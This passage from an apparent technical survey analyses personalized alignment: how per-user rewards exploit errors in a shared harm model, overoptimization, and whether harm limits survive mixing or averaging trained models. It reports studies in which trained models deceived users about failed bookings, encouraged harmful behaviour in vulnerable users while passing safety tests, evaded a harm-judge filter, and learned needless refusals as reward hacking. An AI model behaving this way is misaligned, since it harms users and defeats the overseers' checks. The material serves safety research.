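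A doctor who has depression is a harder case. Her authorization permits information about doses, but her personal constraint forbids it. Under the formula the constraint takes priority, so she can't look up a dose for a patient. The developer could apply the constraint only to her private account, but in a crisis she would still have access to the hospital's system. Either choice will sometimes be wrong, and the developer has to decide which mistake is worse.

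### Personal preferences within universal values

Surveys of personalized alignment mostly describe the same hierarchy. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as universal values that constrain the optimization of personal preferences. But its formula for a user's overall judgment multiplies the response's rating on each quality by the user's attitude to that quality, from −1 to 1, and adds up the results. If harmlessness were just one of those qualities, a strong enough liking for the others could outweigh it, as with any harm penalty. The constraint therefore has to be a separate rule that the sum can't affect.

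*Personalisation within bounds* is more specific about who sets the rules. The provider of the model imposes restrictions that no one can change, mainly on content that is probably illegal. The provider or the company that builds an application can add other restrictions and requirements. Users decide the rest, and no lower level can override a higher one. Kirk and colleagues describe a similar arrangement as overlapping regions, in which users can personalize whatever is technically possible, legal and acceptable to the company.

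In both versions the middle level differs between companies. One developer might let users align a model with far-right or far-left values while another forbids it, so "shared" means shared by the customers of one company. *Personalisation within bounds* also leaves open which restrictions belong at which level. A partial answer is to sort them by kind of harm. Restrictions on severe harm to others belong in the fixed limit when no fact about the user would excuse the harm, and in the defaults when the user's profession might. Restrictions on offensive content belong mostly in the user's own settings.

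None of these levels binds people who run a model themselves. *Personalisation within bounds* points out that anyone with enough skill and computing power can host a model with openly available weights and decide which limits to keep.

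## How personal rewards exploit errors in the harm model

A harm limit applies to the harm model's score, and every harm model gives some harmful answers a safe score. How often a user receives one of these answers depends on their personal reward, because training favors the answers with the highest personal reward among those that pass the limit.

### Overoptimization

Researchers first measured this kind of problem in ordinary reward models. If a developer optimizes a learned reward hard enough, the score keeps improving while the responses get worse. This is called *overoptimization*. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy apologized more and more until training collapsed.

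The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023). Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained much smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the small reward models and scored the results with the large one, whose score counts as the true score in this setup. As optimization continued, the true score rose, peaked and then fell, while the small models' scores kept rising.

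Simple formulas fit these curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, which measures how far optimization has moved the policy. Then

true score = d × (a − b × d) when the developer samples many responses and keeps the best-scoring one

true score = d × (a − b × log d) with reinforcement learning

where a describes the early gains and b how quickly errors in the reward model eat into them. In the first formula the score peaks at d = a / (2b), so halving b doubles the distance a developer can go before quality declines. More training data for the reward model led to less overoptimization.

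Some of Gao and colleagues' results are discouraging for personal rewards. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Few users will supply that many, although pooling data across users reduces the number needed. A KL penalty also didn't improve the true score at a given distance from the starting model. It had the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

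Random error in the reward explains part of the pattern. Suppose a learned score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 4 points above average is then expected to be only 2 points above average in true quality, because selecting for high scores also selects for positive noise. Such noise makes gains smaller but never causes a decline, so the falling part of the curve must have another cause.

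### Searching among the answers that pass

Under a harm limit, the search maximizes personal reward, and the harm model only determines which answers are allowed. Suppose an assistant writes 64 candidate answers to a question, 16 of them harmful. It discards those the harm model flags and gives the user the remaining answer with the highest personal reward. The harm model passes all 48 safe candidates and has a 5% chance of missing each harmful one, independently of the others.

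On average, 0.8 harmful answers pass along with the 48 safe ones. A user who is indifferent between the two kinds receives a harmful answer about 1.6% of the time. A user who prefers every harmful answer to every safe one receives a harmful answer whenever at least one of the 16 passes, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%. The harm model is equally accurate for both users, but the second gets a harmful answer about 35 times as often.

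Ana and Ben fall between these extremes. Suppose Ana's reward is 0.5 points higher for each harmful answer than for each safe one, and Ben's is 6 points higher. The assistant draws from the passing answers with probability proportional to exp(r_u), which is the best policy under a veto when β = 1.

| User | Harm rate with 64 candidates | Harm rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 1.6% | 1.6% |
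| Ana | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| Ben | 51% | 87% |
| Prefers every harmful answer | 56% | Approaches 100% |

The last column is worse because a trained policy can give any answer that the reference model might give, and the harm model always misses some of the harmful ones. With only 64 candidates, Ben is protected whenever the harm model happens to catch all 16 harmful answers. If the reference model's answers have the same mix, missed harmful answers make up 1.25% of them and safe answers 75%, which is odds of 1 to 60. Ben's reward multiplies these odds by about 403. Adding candidates has a similar effect. With 256 candidates, 64 of them harmful, the most eager user's harm rate rises to 96%, while the indifferent user's stays at 1.6%.

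To keep the most eager user's harm rate at 5% with 64 candidates, the harm model could miss only 0.32% of harmful answers, about a sixteenth of its original miss rate. A developer who measures the model's accuracy on ordinary answers would find that 1.6% of those passing are harmful, but would not learn from this that the miss rate needs to be so much lower.

The example assumes that the harm model's errors are independent. If the model instead missed either all of the harmful answers to a question or none of them, the most eager user would receive a harmful answer to 5% of questions. Real errors probably fall between these two cases, since answers with similar wording tend to get similar scores.

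### Different users find different errors

Harm models make more errors on some kinds of answers than on others. Suppose that, on questions about losing weight, one passes dangerous fasting plans written in clinical language and dangerous advice about diet pills written in a chatty tone. Each kind makes up 0.1% of the reference model's answers that pass.

If a user's reward favors the clinical fasting plans by 6 points over everything else, that user gets a fasting plan 29% of the time and the pill advice 0.07% of the time. For a user who likes the chatty tone of the pill advice equally strongly, the figures are reversed. A developer who tests only the first user's assistant will discover the fasting plans and almost certainly miss the pill advice. Testing the reference model wouldn't help much, because 1,000 of its passing answers would contain about one of each. A safety check of a model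 trained on one personal reward therefore doesn't show that the same harm model is safe to use with another.

Users' rewards also differ in how far they move a policy during training. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) reports that some users' reward models are much harder to train a policy on than others, and that even a model that predicts held-out choices accurately can be hard to train on. If a test finds that a user's policy doesn't exploit the harm model's errors, that may only mean training hasn't moved the policy very far yet. The paper proposes using other users as a curriculum, training a policy on easier rewards before a difficult one. That should give more users an assistant that suits them, but it would also make their policies more likely to exploit the harm model's errors.

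#### Training on simulated users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the closest experiment to a personal reward with a veto in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users talk to a chatbot therapist about problems such as a temptation to use drugs. In another, they ask an assistant to book a trip but don't see that the booking tool fails.

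The model learned to behave harmfully within a few rounds of training. In the therapy setting it encouraged harmful behavior in users who wanted encouragement, and in the booking setting it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable, meaning they would reward such encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from details in the conversation and encouraged their harmful behavior, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

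Standard tests of toxicity and *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear) missed this. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the model's scores were no different from before training. Williams and colleagues also mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior but made the model look safer on the tests.

They next used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove conversations it rated harmful from the training data. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, and a 5-point harm scale with anything above 2 removed. They also tried keeping the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. The filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly the best, and their benefits didn't add up when they were combined. In the booking setting, the model trained on filtered data stopped lying about bookings and instead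 learned to talk users out of the trip, which the judge was less likely to catch.

In the booking setting and in one where users ask whether to try something risky, the filter failed because its judge often missed the harm. In the therapy setting and in political conversations, the judge caught most of the harm, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline conversations that remained. Vetoing the final answers instead of filtering the training data should block much of this learned behavior, but it would still let through harm that the judge doesn't detect.

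Language models simulated all the users, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such answers. It also used a single model for all users, adapting to each one through the conversation. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when a separate model is trained for each user, but they didn't test this.

### When a score stops being a good guide

A system with a personal reward and a harm model optimizes two imperfect scores at once. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) examines how errors in one score interact with errors in another.

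Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the line matched the wording of a person's line. The other measured whether the two lines had the same purpose, such as asking a question or giving information. The average of six other text statistics represented true quality. Three compared the wording with the person's line, and three measured variety and length. The researchers chose this average because it shows overoptimization for both rewards, not as a model of what people like.

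Training on either reward alone first raised quality and then lowered it. The reward value at which quality peaks is called the *proxy point*, because beyond it the reward is no longer a useful proxy. A surface that predicts quality from both rewards was then fitted to the combined data from all these runs. Its highest point didn't match the two proxy points found separately.

A made-up formula shows how this can happen. Suppose two rewards, m and i, partly measure the same thing, and quality equals (m + i) − (m + i)²/2. If either reward stays at zero, quality peaks when the other is 1. But a developer who raises both to 1 gets a quality of zero, no better than before training. Quality is highest when the two rewards add up to 1, such as 0.5 and 0.5.

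#### Holding each score at its proxy point

Moskovitz and colleagues used constrained training to stop at the joint proxy point. Their most successful version kept the policy as close as possible to the original GPT-2 while holding each reward exactly at its target. Each reward has a multiplier, as in other constrained training, but here it can become negative, so training pushes a reward back down if it rises past its target.

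A second version required each reward to be at or above its target. It did nearly as well, though one reward drifted past its proxy point. Both versions outperformed training on a fixed weighted sum, even though the researchers used ten runs to find good weights for the sum, as many as they used to find the proxy points. When they trained three times as long, the constrained method held up better than the fixed weights, which they had tuned for the shorter run.

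Another version, which maximized the weighted sum while keeping each reward below its target, did worse, and its multipliers swung back and forth during training. Setting the targets 10% too low sped up early progress but lowered final quality. Setting them 10% too high brought overoptimization back. The joint targets worked better than the separately measured ones.

The method needs a way to measure true quality, at least occasionally. To avoid ten preliminary runs, Moskovitz and colleagues also adjusted the targets during a single run, using a standard search procedure that tries a few combinations, drops the worst and moves toward the better ones. This worked well and saved a lot of computation, but only a small range of targets was achievable, so the search may have started close to a good answer.

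This suggests that, with personal rewards, the harm score at which the harm model stops being reliable may differ from user to user. Ana's assistant might be safe at an average harm score of −3, while Ben's reaches the same score with dangerous advice that sounds responsible. Moskovitz and colleagues didn't test this. They used two fixed rewards, one small model and a synthetic measure of quality. To find the reliable range for each user, a developer would need people to judge the harm in the answers each user receives, which would be expensive.

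Holding a score steady may also not be enough. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested the constrained method on a larger model, Alpaca-7B. The learned reward stayed near its target, but the true score kept changing. Many policies have the same average learned reward, so training can still replace good answers with bad ones that score equally well.

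### Needless refusal

A harm model can also be wrong in the other direction, making refusal an easy way to get a good score. Training will then produce refusals of harmless questions. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, using models that had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones.

Their simplest reward scored only whether the model refused. The table lists the points for each kind of question, before small adjustments for length and repetition.

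| Question | Refuse | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

These points reward the right decision when a question is clearly dangerous or clearly harmless. When a model can't tell which it is, it does better to refuse whenever the chance of danger exceeds one third. The training set had 415 harmless and 234 dangerous questions, so a model that refused all of them without looking at the images would earn an average of +0.12 points, while one that answered all of them would earn −0.12.

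After training, a much larger model judged which responses had exploited the reward. It counted needless refusals, stock phrases such as "I cannot assist", and answers that ignored the question or were too cautious to be useful. A second reward gave points for sharing words with a good reference answer and, unlike the first, did not favor refusing ambiguous questions. The table gives the share of responses that the judge counted as exploits.

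| Model size (parameters) | First reward | Second reward | Second reward, ambiguous questions included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 19.9% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 19.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 15.8% |

Larger models and a better reward both helped, but neither solved the problem. With the original reward, 54.9% of the largest model's responses were worse than before reinforcement learning. With the better reward, its average response improved, but 26.4% got worse. Training created many of these failures. In several settings, responses that earned more reward than the earlier model's exploited the reward more often than responses overall did.

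Yao and colleagues also tried adding points for mentioning things visible in the image. Checking only for matching words made the problem worse at every model size, because a response could list objects without using them to answer. On a separate chart task, using a stronger model to judge whether the response relied on the image reduced exploitation from 10.0% to 8.5%. These results all come from one model family and rely on an automatic judge, so the exact percentages may not carry over. The rewards were also hand-written formulas, unlike a harm model, which learns its scores from labels.

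Learned harm models can similarly favor refusal when they give high harm scores to answers containing alarming words such as "lock picking", as Pandit and colleagues found with Safe RLHF's harm model. That model scored two safe answers 0.80 and 0.70, where any score above zero means harmful. Pandit and colleagues' own model scored them 0.05 and 0.35 on its scale and classified both as safe. Useful answers to a locksmith's technical questions would receive a high penalty, and constrained training would raise λ further if those answers pushed the average harm score over the limit.

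Under a veto, Ben's strong preference for dangerous diets gets him the ones the harm model misses, but the locksmith's strong preference for technical detail can't get him the safe answers the model wrongly flags. With a finite harm penalty, a strong preference can override correct warnings as well as false alarms.

### Stricter thresholds

Researchers have tested several remedies for overoptimization and for breaches of a harm limit, but the studies below all used one reward for everyone. We can therefore only infer how well the remedies would work with personal rewards and a shared harm model.

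The simplest remedy is to reject answers whose harm score is near the threshold. Suppose harm scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is +1.64 for harmful answers and −1.64 for safe ones. The table shows the results for the most eager user with 64 candidate answers, 16 of them harmful.

| Highest harm score allowed | Harmful answers missed | Eager user's harm rate | Safe answers blocked |
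|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 56% | 5% |
| −0.68 | 1% | 15% | 17% |
| −1.45 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 42% |

Giving this user the same protection the indifferent user had at the start requires blocking 42% of safe answers for everyone. Many of the 48 safe candidates would still pass, but the blocked ones would tend to be frank answers on sensitive subjects. A developer could use a stricter threshold only for users whose rewards favor borderline answers, just as it could use separate multipliers.

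A stricter threshold catches missed harmful answers only if the harm model scores them near the border. If it misclassifies the clinical fasting plan as good medical advice and scores it −3, no threshold in the table will catch it. Optimization makes such confident errors more common, because they are the only harmful answers that still pass once the borderline ones are excluded.

The high-confidence test by Chittepu and colleagues also tightens a limit, but only to allow for sampling error. It assumes the harm score is correct, so it can't reveal the harm model's mistakes.

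### Several harm models instead of one

Another remedy is to train several models and use the most cautious. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data, with different random starting values and a different order of examples. They compared using the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty that grows with the models' disagreement.

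The setup followed that of Gao and colleagues, with a large reward model in place of human labelers, except that 25% of the labels were deliberately wrong to imitate human disagreement. When the assistant chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, the two cautious methods prevented overoptimization completely. All three methods improved the final true score, by up to about 30% with correct labels and 75% with noisy ones. With reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which greatly reduced performance.

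A cautious way to enforce a harm limit is to allow an answer only if every harm model passes it. If five models each missed 5% of harmful answers independently, all five would miss the same one about three times in ten million, and even the most eager user would almost never get a harmful answer. But models trained on the same labels from the same starting point miss many of the same harmful answers. If all five miss the same 2%, that user still gets a harmful answer 28% of the time. Requiring every model to pass an answer also blocks more safe ones. If each model independently flags 5% of safe answers, the five together block 23%.

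In a later comparison, Dai and colleagues found that ensembles of four reward models did not prevent overoptimization, which they attribute to the models making the same mistakes on unfamiliar answers. A harm model trained on different labels, or one that works differently, would probably add more protection than a fifth model of the same kind.

A developer could also use an ensemble for the personal reward. One user's few choices provide little information about harmful answers, so different reward models fitted to those choices should give such answers different scores. Using the lowest score would reduce the pressure toward harm that comes from guesswork. It would not reduce the pressure toward harm in Ben's case, because he does prefer the crash diet and his choices show this clearly.

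### Staying where the reward model has evidence

A reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it learned from, so Dai and colleagues try to keep the policy among familiar answers. Their reward model has a second output that predicts the next word in its training data. If the policy picks a word to which this output gives almost no probability, the method assigns the whole continuation the lowest possible value. Words that occur in the training data keep their normal value, so in theory the method still finds the best policy among familiar answers. A KL penalty, by comparison, discourages every departure from the starting model, including harmless ones.

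In their experiments, a reward model agreed with a larger one about 75.9% of the time on answers containing only familiar word choices, and 58.1% of the time on other answers. The share of unfamiliar answers grew during ordinary training but stayed low with the new method. With the new method, both the learned and the true score kept rising for reward models of three sizes. The new method also reached a higher final true score than a KL penalty, ensembles or the method of Moskovitz and colleagues.

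With personal rewards, the familiar answers should be those in the harm model's training data, so that no user's reward can lead the policy to kinds of answers that nobody has judged for harm. This would prevent some of the worst surprises. But the reward model was still wrong about a quarter of the time on familiar answers, and a harm model that misses 5% of ordinary harmful answers would still miss them. The method could also restrict people with unusual interests, whose questions are rare in any training data. The researchers suggest using multiple reward models in future work and note that a new kind of question may have no familiar answers.

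### Retraining on what users' models produce

The remaining remedy is to find and correct the errors. After each round of training, the developer collects new judgments on the latest model's answers, retrains the reward model, and trains the policy again.

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict that covering the same total distance d in k equal rounds would add b × d × log k to the true score. Each new round would add less than the one before, with 0.69 × b × d from the second, 0.41 × b × d from the third and 0.29 × b × d from the fourth.

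In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF, using 1,000 instructions per round and a large reward model in place of people. The policy and reward models were small, with at most 410 million parameters. Overoptimization shrank with every round, and the gains leveled off after about three, much as the formula suggests. In the first round, the true score became negative when training moved the policy far enough from the original model. In later rounds it stayed positive, but a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

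The best approach was to train the reward model on all the judgments collected so far and restart the policy from the original model each time. Continuing from the previous policy was risky because an overoptimized policy was hard to repair, even with a better reward model. If this holds for harm models, a developer who finds a dangerous error in Ben's assistant should correct the harm model and retrain the policy from the reference model.

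Huang and colleagues propose an alternative that needs less computation. It updates only a small part of the reward model at every step and gives that model access to the policy's internal activations. On a standard test of chat responses, this raised the trained model's win rate by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points. However, the method collects no new human judgments. Each update treats the response with the highest current score as the better one and the response with the lowest as the worse. A harm model updated this way would probably not correct its error if it confidently scored a harmful answer as safe.

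Because all users share one harm model, retraining it on errors found with one user helps the others. If Ben's assistant gets clinical-sounding fasting plans past the harm model, a few corrected labels protect everybody else from them too. But the errors differ between users' models, so the developer has to collect answers from many of them, and people have to judge those answers for harm without relying on the harm model. The most useful answers to check have both a high personal reward and a safe harm score, and users with extreme rewards should come first.

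Progress could still be slow for those users. If each round of corrections halved the share of harmful answers the harm model misses, the most eager user's harm rate in the 64-candidate example would fall from 56% to 33%, then 18%, then 9.5%. After three rounds, it would still be above the indifferent user's starting rate of 1.6%.

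## Whether a harm limit survives the mixing of trained models

Finding and correcting a harm model's errors is slow even for one assistant, and a developer with a million users can't train and check a separate assistant for each. Many personalized systems therefore train a few models on different rewards and mix them in proportions that suit each user. Each trained model may meet the harm limit, but users get their answers from a mixture that the developer hasn't trained.

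### A few models instead of one per user

Users may care about both the completeness and the accuracy of a summary but weigh the two differently. A developer can train one model for each weighting, but small differences in weighting can change the best model a lot, so a close fit takes many models. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) trains only one model per reward, all from the same starting model, and then averages their parameters. A user who weighs the rewards 70 to 30 gets a model whose parameters are each 0.7 times the first model's value plus 0.3 times the second's. This *weight interpolation* needs no further training, and the result takes no more compute to run than a single model. With LLaMA-7B, an early open model, the averaged models reached trade-offs between two summary rewards close to those of models trained separately for each weighting.

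Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, applied the idea to personal taste. They considered three dimensions, each with two opposite preferences: simple or expert language, short or thorough answers, and a friendly or unfriendly tone. A user picks one preference from each dimension, which gives eight combinations, but the developer trains only six models, one per preference, and averages three of them for each user. Ten such dimensions would have 1,024 combinations but need only 20 models.

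In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the averaged models had an average win rate of 55.2% against five alternatives, the highest of the six methods. With human judges their rate was 55.3%, behind a single model trained on all eight combinations at once, which won 58.7%. None of the preferences concerned harm, so these results don't show what happens to a harm limit.

Developers can also mix models without changing their parameters. In *decoding-time mixing*, every model predicts the next token and the system combines the predictions, so generating each token requires running every model. A simpler option is to pick one model at random for each response, which requires storing all the models but running only one. In all three methods, each model i has a positive weight w_i in the user's mixture, and the weights add up to 1.

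### Multiplying predictions

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen et al., 2024) introduces multi-objective decoding (MOD), the best-understood method of mixing models at decoding time. MOD raises each model's probability for a token to the power of its weight w_i, multiplies the results and picks the token with the highest product.

The reason for multiplying becomes clear if the models are ideal. Suppose that model i is the best policy for the penalized reward r_i − λ_i c, so that its probabilities are proportional to π_ref × exp((r_i − λ_i c) / β), as in the earlier solution for training on a reward. Raising each to the power w_i and multiplying them gives

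π₁^w₁ × π₂^w₂ × … ∝ π_ref × exp((Σ w_i r_i − (Σ w_i λ_i) × c) / β)

The factor π_ref appears to the power of 1 because the weights add up to 1. The right-hand side is the best policy for the weighted sum of the rewards with a harm multiplier of Σ w_i λ_i, the weighted average of the models' multipliers. The mixture is therefore the policy the developer would get by training on the weighted sum with that multiplier.

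Mixing Ana's and Ben's models preserves the limit. Their multipliers at a harm rate of 5% are 1.72 and 4.47, so an equal mixture has a multiplier of 3.10. Its reward gap is 3.25, the average of 0.5 and 6, and it recommends the crash diet 5% of the time. With only two possible answers, the mixture's log-odds are the average of the two models' log-odds, so its harm rate must lie between theirs.

#### Two models at 10%, a mixture at 62.5%

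Once there are three possible answers, mixing models can break the limit. Suppose a user asks how to lose weight, and the possible answers are diet pills (H, harmful), a meal plan (A, safe) and a running program (B, safe). One model was trained for people who like cooking and hate exercise, and the other for people with the opposite tastes. Each model meets a limit of 10% on harmful answers.

| Answer | First model | Second model | Product at equal weights | Mixture |
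|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, diet pills | 10% | 10% | 0.100 | 62.5% |
| A, meal plan | 89.9% | 0.1% | 0.030 | 18.7% |
| B, running program | 0.1% | 89.9% | 0.030 | 18.7% |

The products add up to 0.16, so dividing the pills' product of 0.100 by that sum gives them a probability of 62.5%. If the pills score +1 for harm and the safe answers score −1, each model averages −0.8, but the mixture averages +0.25, which is above the threshold between safe and harmful.

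Multiplying the models' probabilities favors answers that no model makes very unlikely. The first model almost never gives the running program, the second almost never gives the meal plan, and the pills are the only answer that both give at a moderate rate. In general, if all the models give an answer with the same probability p, the mixture gives it with probability p / Z, where Z is the sum of the products over all answers. Z is 1 when the models agree completely and shrinks as they diverge. The risk is therefore greatest when the models serve very different tastes, which is when mixing them is most useful.

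Even a small weight on the second model is harmful. The mixture recommends the pills 18% of the time at weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and 45% of the time at 0.7 and 0.3.

The mixture is still the best policy for the averaged reward at the averaged multiplier, but the averaged reward needs a larger multiplier. With β = 1, getting back to 10% takes a multiplier 1.35 higher than the average, and a developer could fit that value while the system generates text.

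Mixing can also make a system safer. Suppose two models each give a shared safe answer 90% of the time and a harmful answer 10% of the time, but prefer different harmful answers. Each gives its preferred one 9.9% of the time and the other model's 0.1% of the time. If we mix the models equally by averaging their log-probabilities and renormalizing, the mixture gives a harmful answer only 2.2% of the time. The harm rate falls because the models disagree about which harmful answer to give. It would rise if they agreed on the harmful answer and disagreed about the safe one.

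#### Word by word

The calculation so far multiplies the probabilities of whole answers, but MOD works one token at a time, so word order can change the result. If the three answers begin with three different words, the mixture still gives the pills 62.5% of the time. If the two safe answers share their first word, both models give that word 90% of the time, and so does the mixture. After that, the models disagree only about which safe plan to give, so the rate for the pills stays at 10%. If the pills and the meal plan share their first word instead, the mixture gives the pills 70% of the time.

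Those figures assume that the system draws each token at random from the mixture. Shi and colleagues instead take the most probable token. Under that rule, in the case with three different opening words, each model alone would always give its safe answer, but the mixture would always recommend the pills. Shi and colleagues note that decoding token by token from a distribution over whole responses may degrade performance.

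Real models also only approximate their best policies. Shi and colleagues prove that if every model's log-probabilities are within ε of the ideal ones, the mixture's shortfall in the overall objective is at most 2β × exp(C) × ε, where C limits how far the models are from the reference model. The harm rate can still be well above a limit, because the bound applies only to the overall objective.

#### Bans and the weight on harmlessness

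A ban survives multiplication better than a limit on average harm does. Zero raised to any positive power is zero, so if one model in the mixture never gives the pills, the mixture never gives them either, however small that model's weight. The zero has to be exact, because a model that gives the pills once in a million answers, mixed in at a weight of 0.1, multiplies the pills' product by 0.25 rather than zero. As with a veto on a single model, an exact zero requires a filter. Several filters together can rule out every answer. If one model never gives the meal plan or the pills, and the other never gives the running program, the mixture can give none of the three. All the models should therefore allow at least one common answer, such as a refusal.

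Some systems train one model for harmlessness and leave the harm penalty out of the others. The user's weights then set the size of the penalty. Suppose one model is trained on the personal reward r alone and another on −10c. If their weights are 1 − w and w, the mixture is the best policy for (1 − w) × r − 10w × c. With an indifferent reference model and β = 1, keeping the crash diet to 5% requires a w of 17% for Ana and 34% for Ben. At w = 0, the mixture has no harm penalty.

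MOD accepts negative weights, which reverse a model's training. Shi and colleagues mixed a model trained for better answers with one trained for safer answers, both based on Alpaca-7B. The average harmlessness score, where higher means safer, was −8.26 with a weight of 0 on the safer model and −14.88 with a weight of −4. At −4, one answer enthusiastically described how to burn down a house. A developer who lets users choose the weights therefore has to enforce a minimum harmlessness weight.

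Training every model with the same multiplier λ is another protection. The averaged multiplier is then always λ, so the user's choice of weights cannot lower the penalty on harm. The mixture can still break the limit, though, because the two models in the diet pill example could have identical multipliers.

### Choosing one model at random

A random choice has the strongest guarantee for an average limit and the simplest proof. For each response, the system picks model i with probability w_i and lets it write the whole answer. The average harm of the responses is then

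w₁H₁ + w₂H₂ + …

where H_i is the average harm of model i. If every H_i is at most d, so is this sum. The same holds for a limit on the share of harmful responses and for a limit on each prompt. In the example, an equal random choice recommends the pills 10% of the time and each safe plan 45% of the time. Because the example is symmetrical, constrained training on the averaged reward would produce exactly the same rates.

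The guarantee covers every possible weighting, so a developer who has tested six models does not need to test their random mixtures separately. One condition is that the weights must not depend on the prompt. Suppose one model gives harmful answers to 10% of diet questions and to no money questions, and another does the reverse. If both kinds of question are equally common, each model has a harm rate of 5%, and so does a random choice between them. But a router that sends diet questions to the first model and money questions to the second has a harm rate of 10%.

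The system also has to choose a model once per response. If it drew a new model for every token, one model could continue what another had begun and produce text that neither would have written. If the limit applies to a whole conversation, the system has to keep the same model throughout, because switching halfway can break a limit on the total, as in Lin and Brown's counterexample.

Choosing among models at random preserves a ban on harmful answers only if every model has that ban. If one model never gives harmful answers and another does so 20% of the time, an equal random choice between them gives harmful answers 10% of the time. Multiplying the models' probabilities would instead preserve a ban that any one of them has.

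Random choice is also a poor way to personalize, because most of the preferences that soups are meant to combine, such as tone and length, should apply to the same answer. Someone who wants short, friendly answers would get a short answer from one model and a friendly answer from the other, and seldom one that is both. Alternating between the two plans may be fine for a user who likes cooking and running about equally.

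### Averaging parameters

No formula predicts how a network with averaged parameters will behave, because a network's output is not a simple function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues instead rely on two working hypotheses. The first is that an averaged model scores at least as well on each reward as the weighted average of the original models' scores. The second is that models made by averaging reach the best available trade-offs between the rewards.

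If the first hypothesis held for harmlessness, a limit on average harm that every model meets would also hold for the averaged model. Its harm would be no higher than the weighted average of the models' harm, which is the average harm from picking one of them at random with the same weights. Rame and colleagues found support for both hypotheses in tasks from summarizing to image captioning. They also proved that both hold approximately in a simplified setting where the models stay close together and each reward is a quadratic function of the parameters. Nobody has proved them for real language models.

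Shi and colleagues prove that the second hypothesis can fail. With the usual KL penalty, for some networks and rewards, no average of the trained models' parameters gives the best policy for the weighted sum of the rewards. Their counterexample has three answers and three rewards, and each reward favors one answer. The network computes an answer's score by multiplying two parameters. Training on one reward sets both parameters of the favored answer to 1 and leaves the others at 0.

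Averaging the models with weights a₁, a₂ and a₃ sets both parameters in pair i to a_i, so the scores are a₁², a₂² and a₃². If a user weights the rewards 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the best policy needs scores that are one third apart. The square roots of three such scores add up to at least 1.39, but the averaging weights must add up to 1, so no choice of weights produces the best policy.

The same mechanism can weaken a harm penalty. Suppose that without safety training, the log-odds of a harmful answer would be +1. Each of two models has learned to lower them by 4, the product of two parameters that both equal 2. The models use different pairs of parameters, and each model's unused pair is 0. Each model's log-odds are therefore −3, which is a harm rate of 4.7%. Averaging the models sets all four parameters to 1, so each pair lowers the log-odds by only 1. The averaged model's log-odds are −1, and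 its harm rate is 27%. MOD would average the log-odds instead and keep the rate at 4.7%.

Two networks can also behave identically but work badly when averaged. An attention layer, the part of a language model that relates words to one another, multiplies two parameter matrices called Q and K. Changing the sign of both leaves their product, and so the model's behavior, unchanged, but averaging the altered model with the original cancels both matrices. Shi and colleagues flipped these signs in the last two layers of one of a pair of T5 models trained for relevance and factual accuracy. MOD performed as before, while the averaged models did clearly worse than MOD. Models trained from the same starting point are unlikely to differ by an exact sign flip, so this experiment shows only that two models' behavior doesn't determine how well their average will work.

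Averaging parameters is the same as mixing predictions in one case, when the models differ only in their last layer and that layer is linear. Each token's score before conversion to a probability is then a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, so averaging the parameters averages the scores, which is the same as multiplying the probabilities and rescaling them. The averaged model is therefore optimal in the same sense as MOD, and it also recommends the diet pills 62.5% of the time.

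*A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) derives a bound on the error of an averaged model. More training steps and higher learning rates improve each model on its own task but increase the error that appears after averaging, so the averaged model's quality first rises with training and then falls. Thousands of image-classification models followed this pattern. If it extends to language models, averaging is riskiest for strong personal rewards trained with a small β, because these move a model furthest from its starting point.

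### Harmlessness scores after mixing

The early experiments tested the first hypothesis on harmlessness only indirectly. Shi and colleagues trained three LLaMA-2 7B models, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, and mixed them with ten different weightings. A learned reward model scored the harmlessness of the answers, with higher scores meaning safer answers. Before mixing, the helpfulness model scored −1.15, the harmlessness model 1.62 and the humor model 0.45. The table also shows the score that a random choice between the models would get, which is the weighted average of these three scores.

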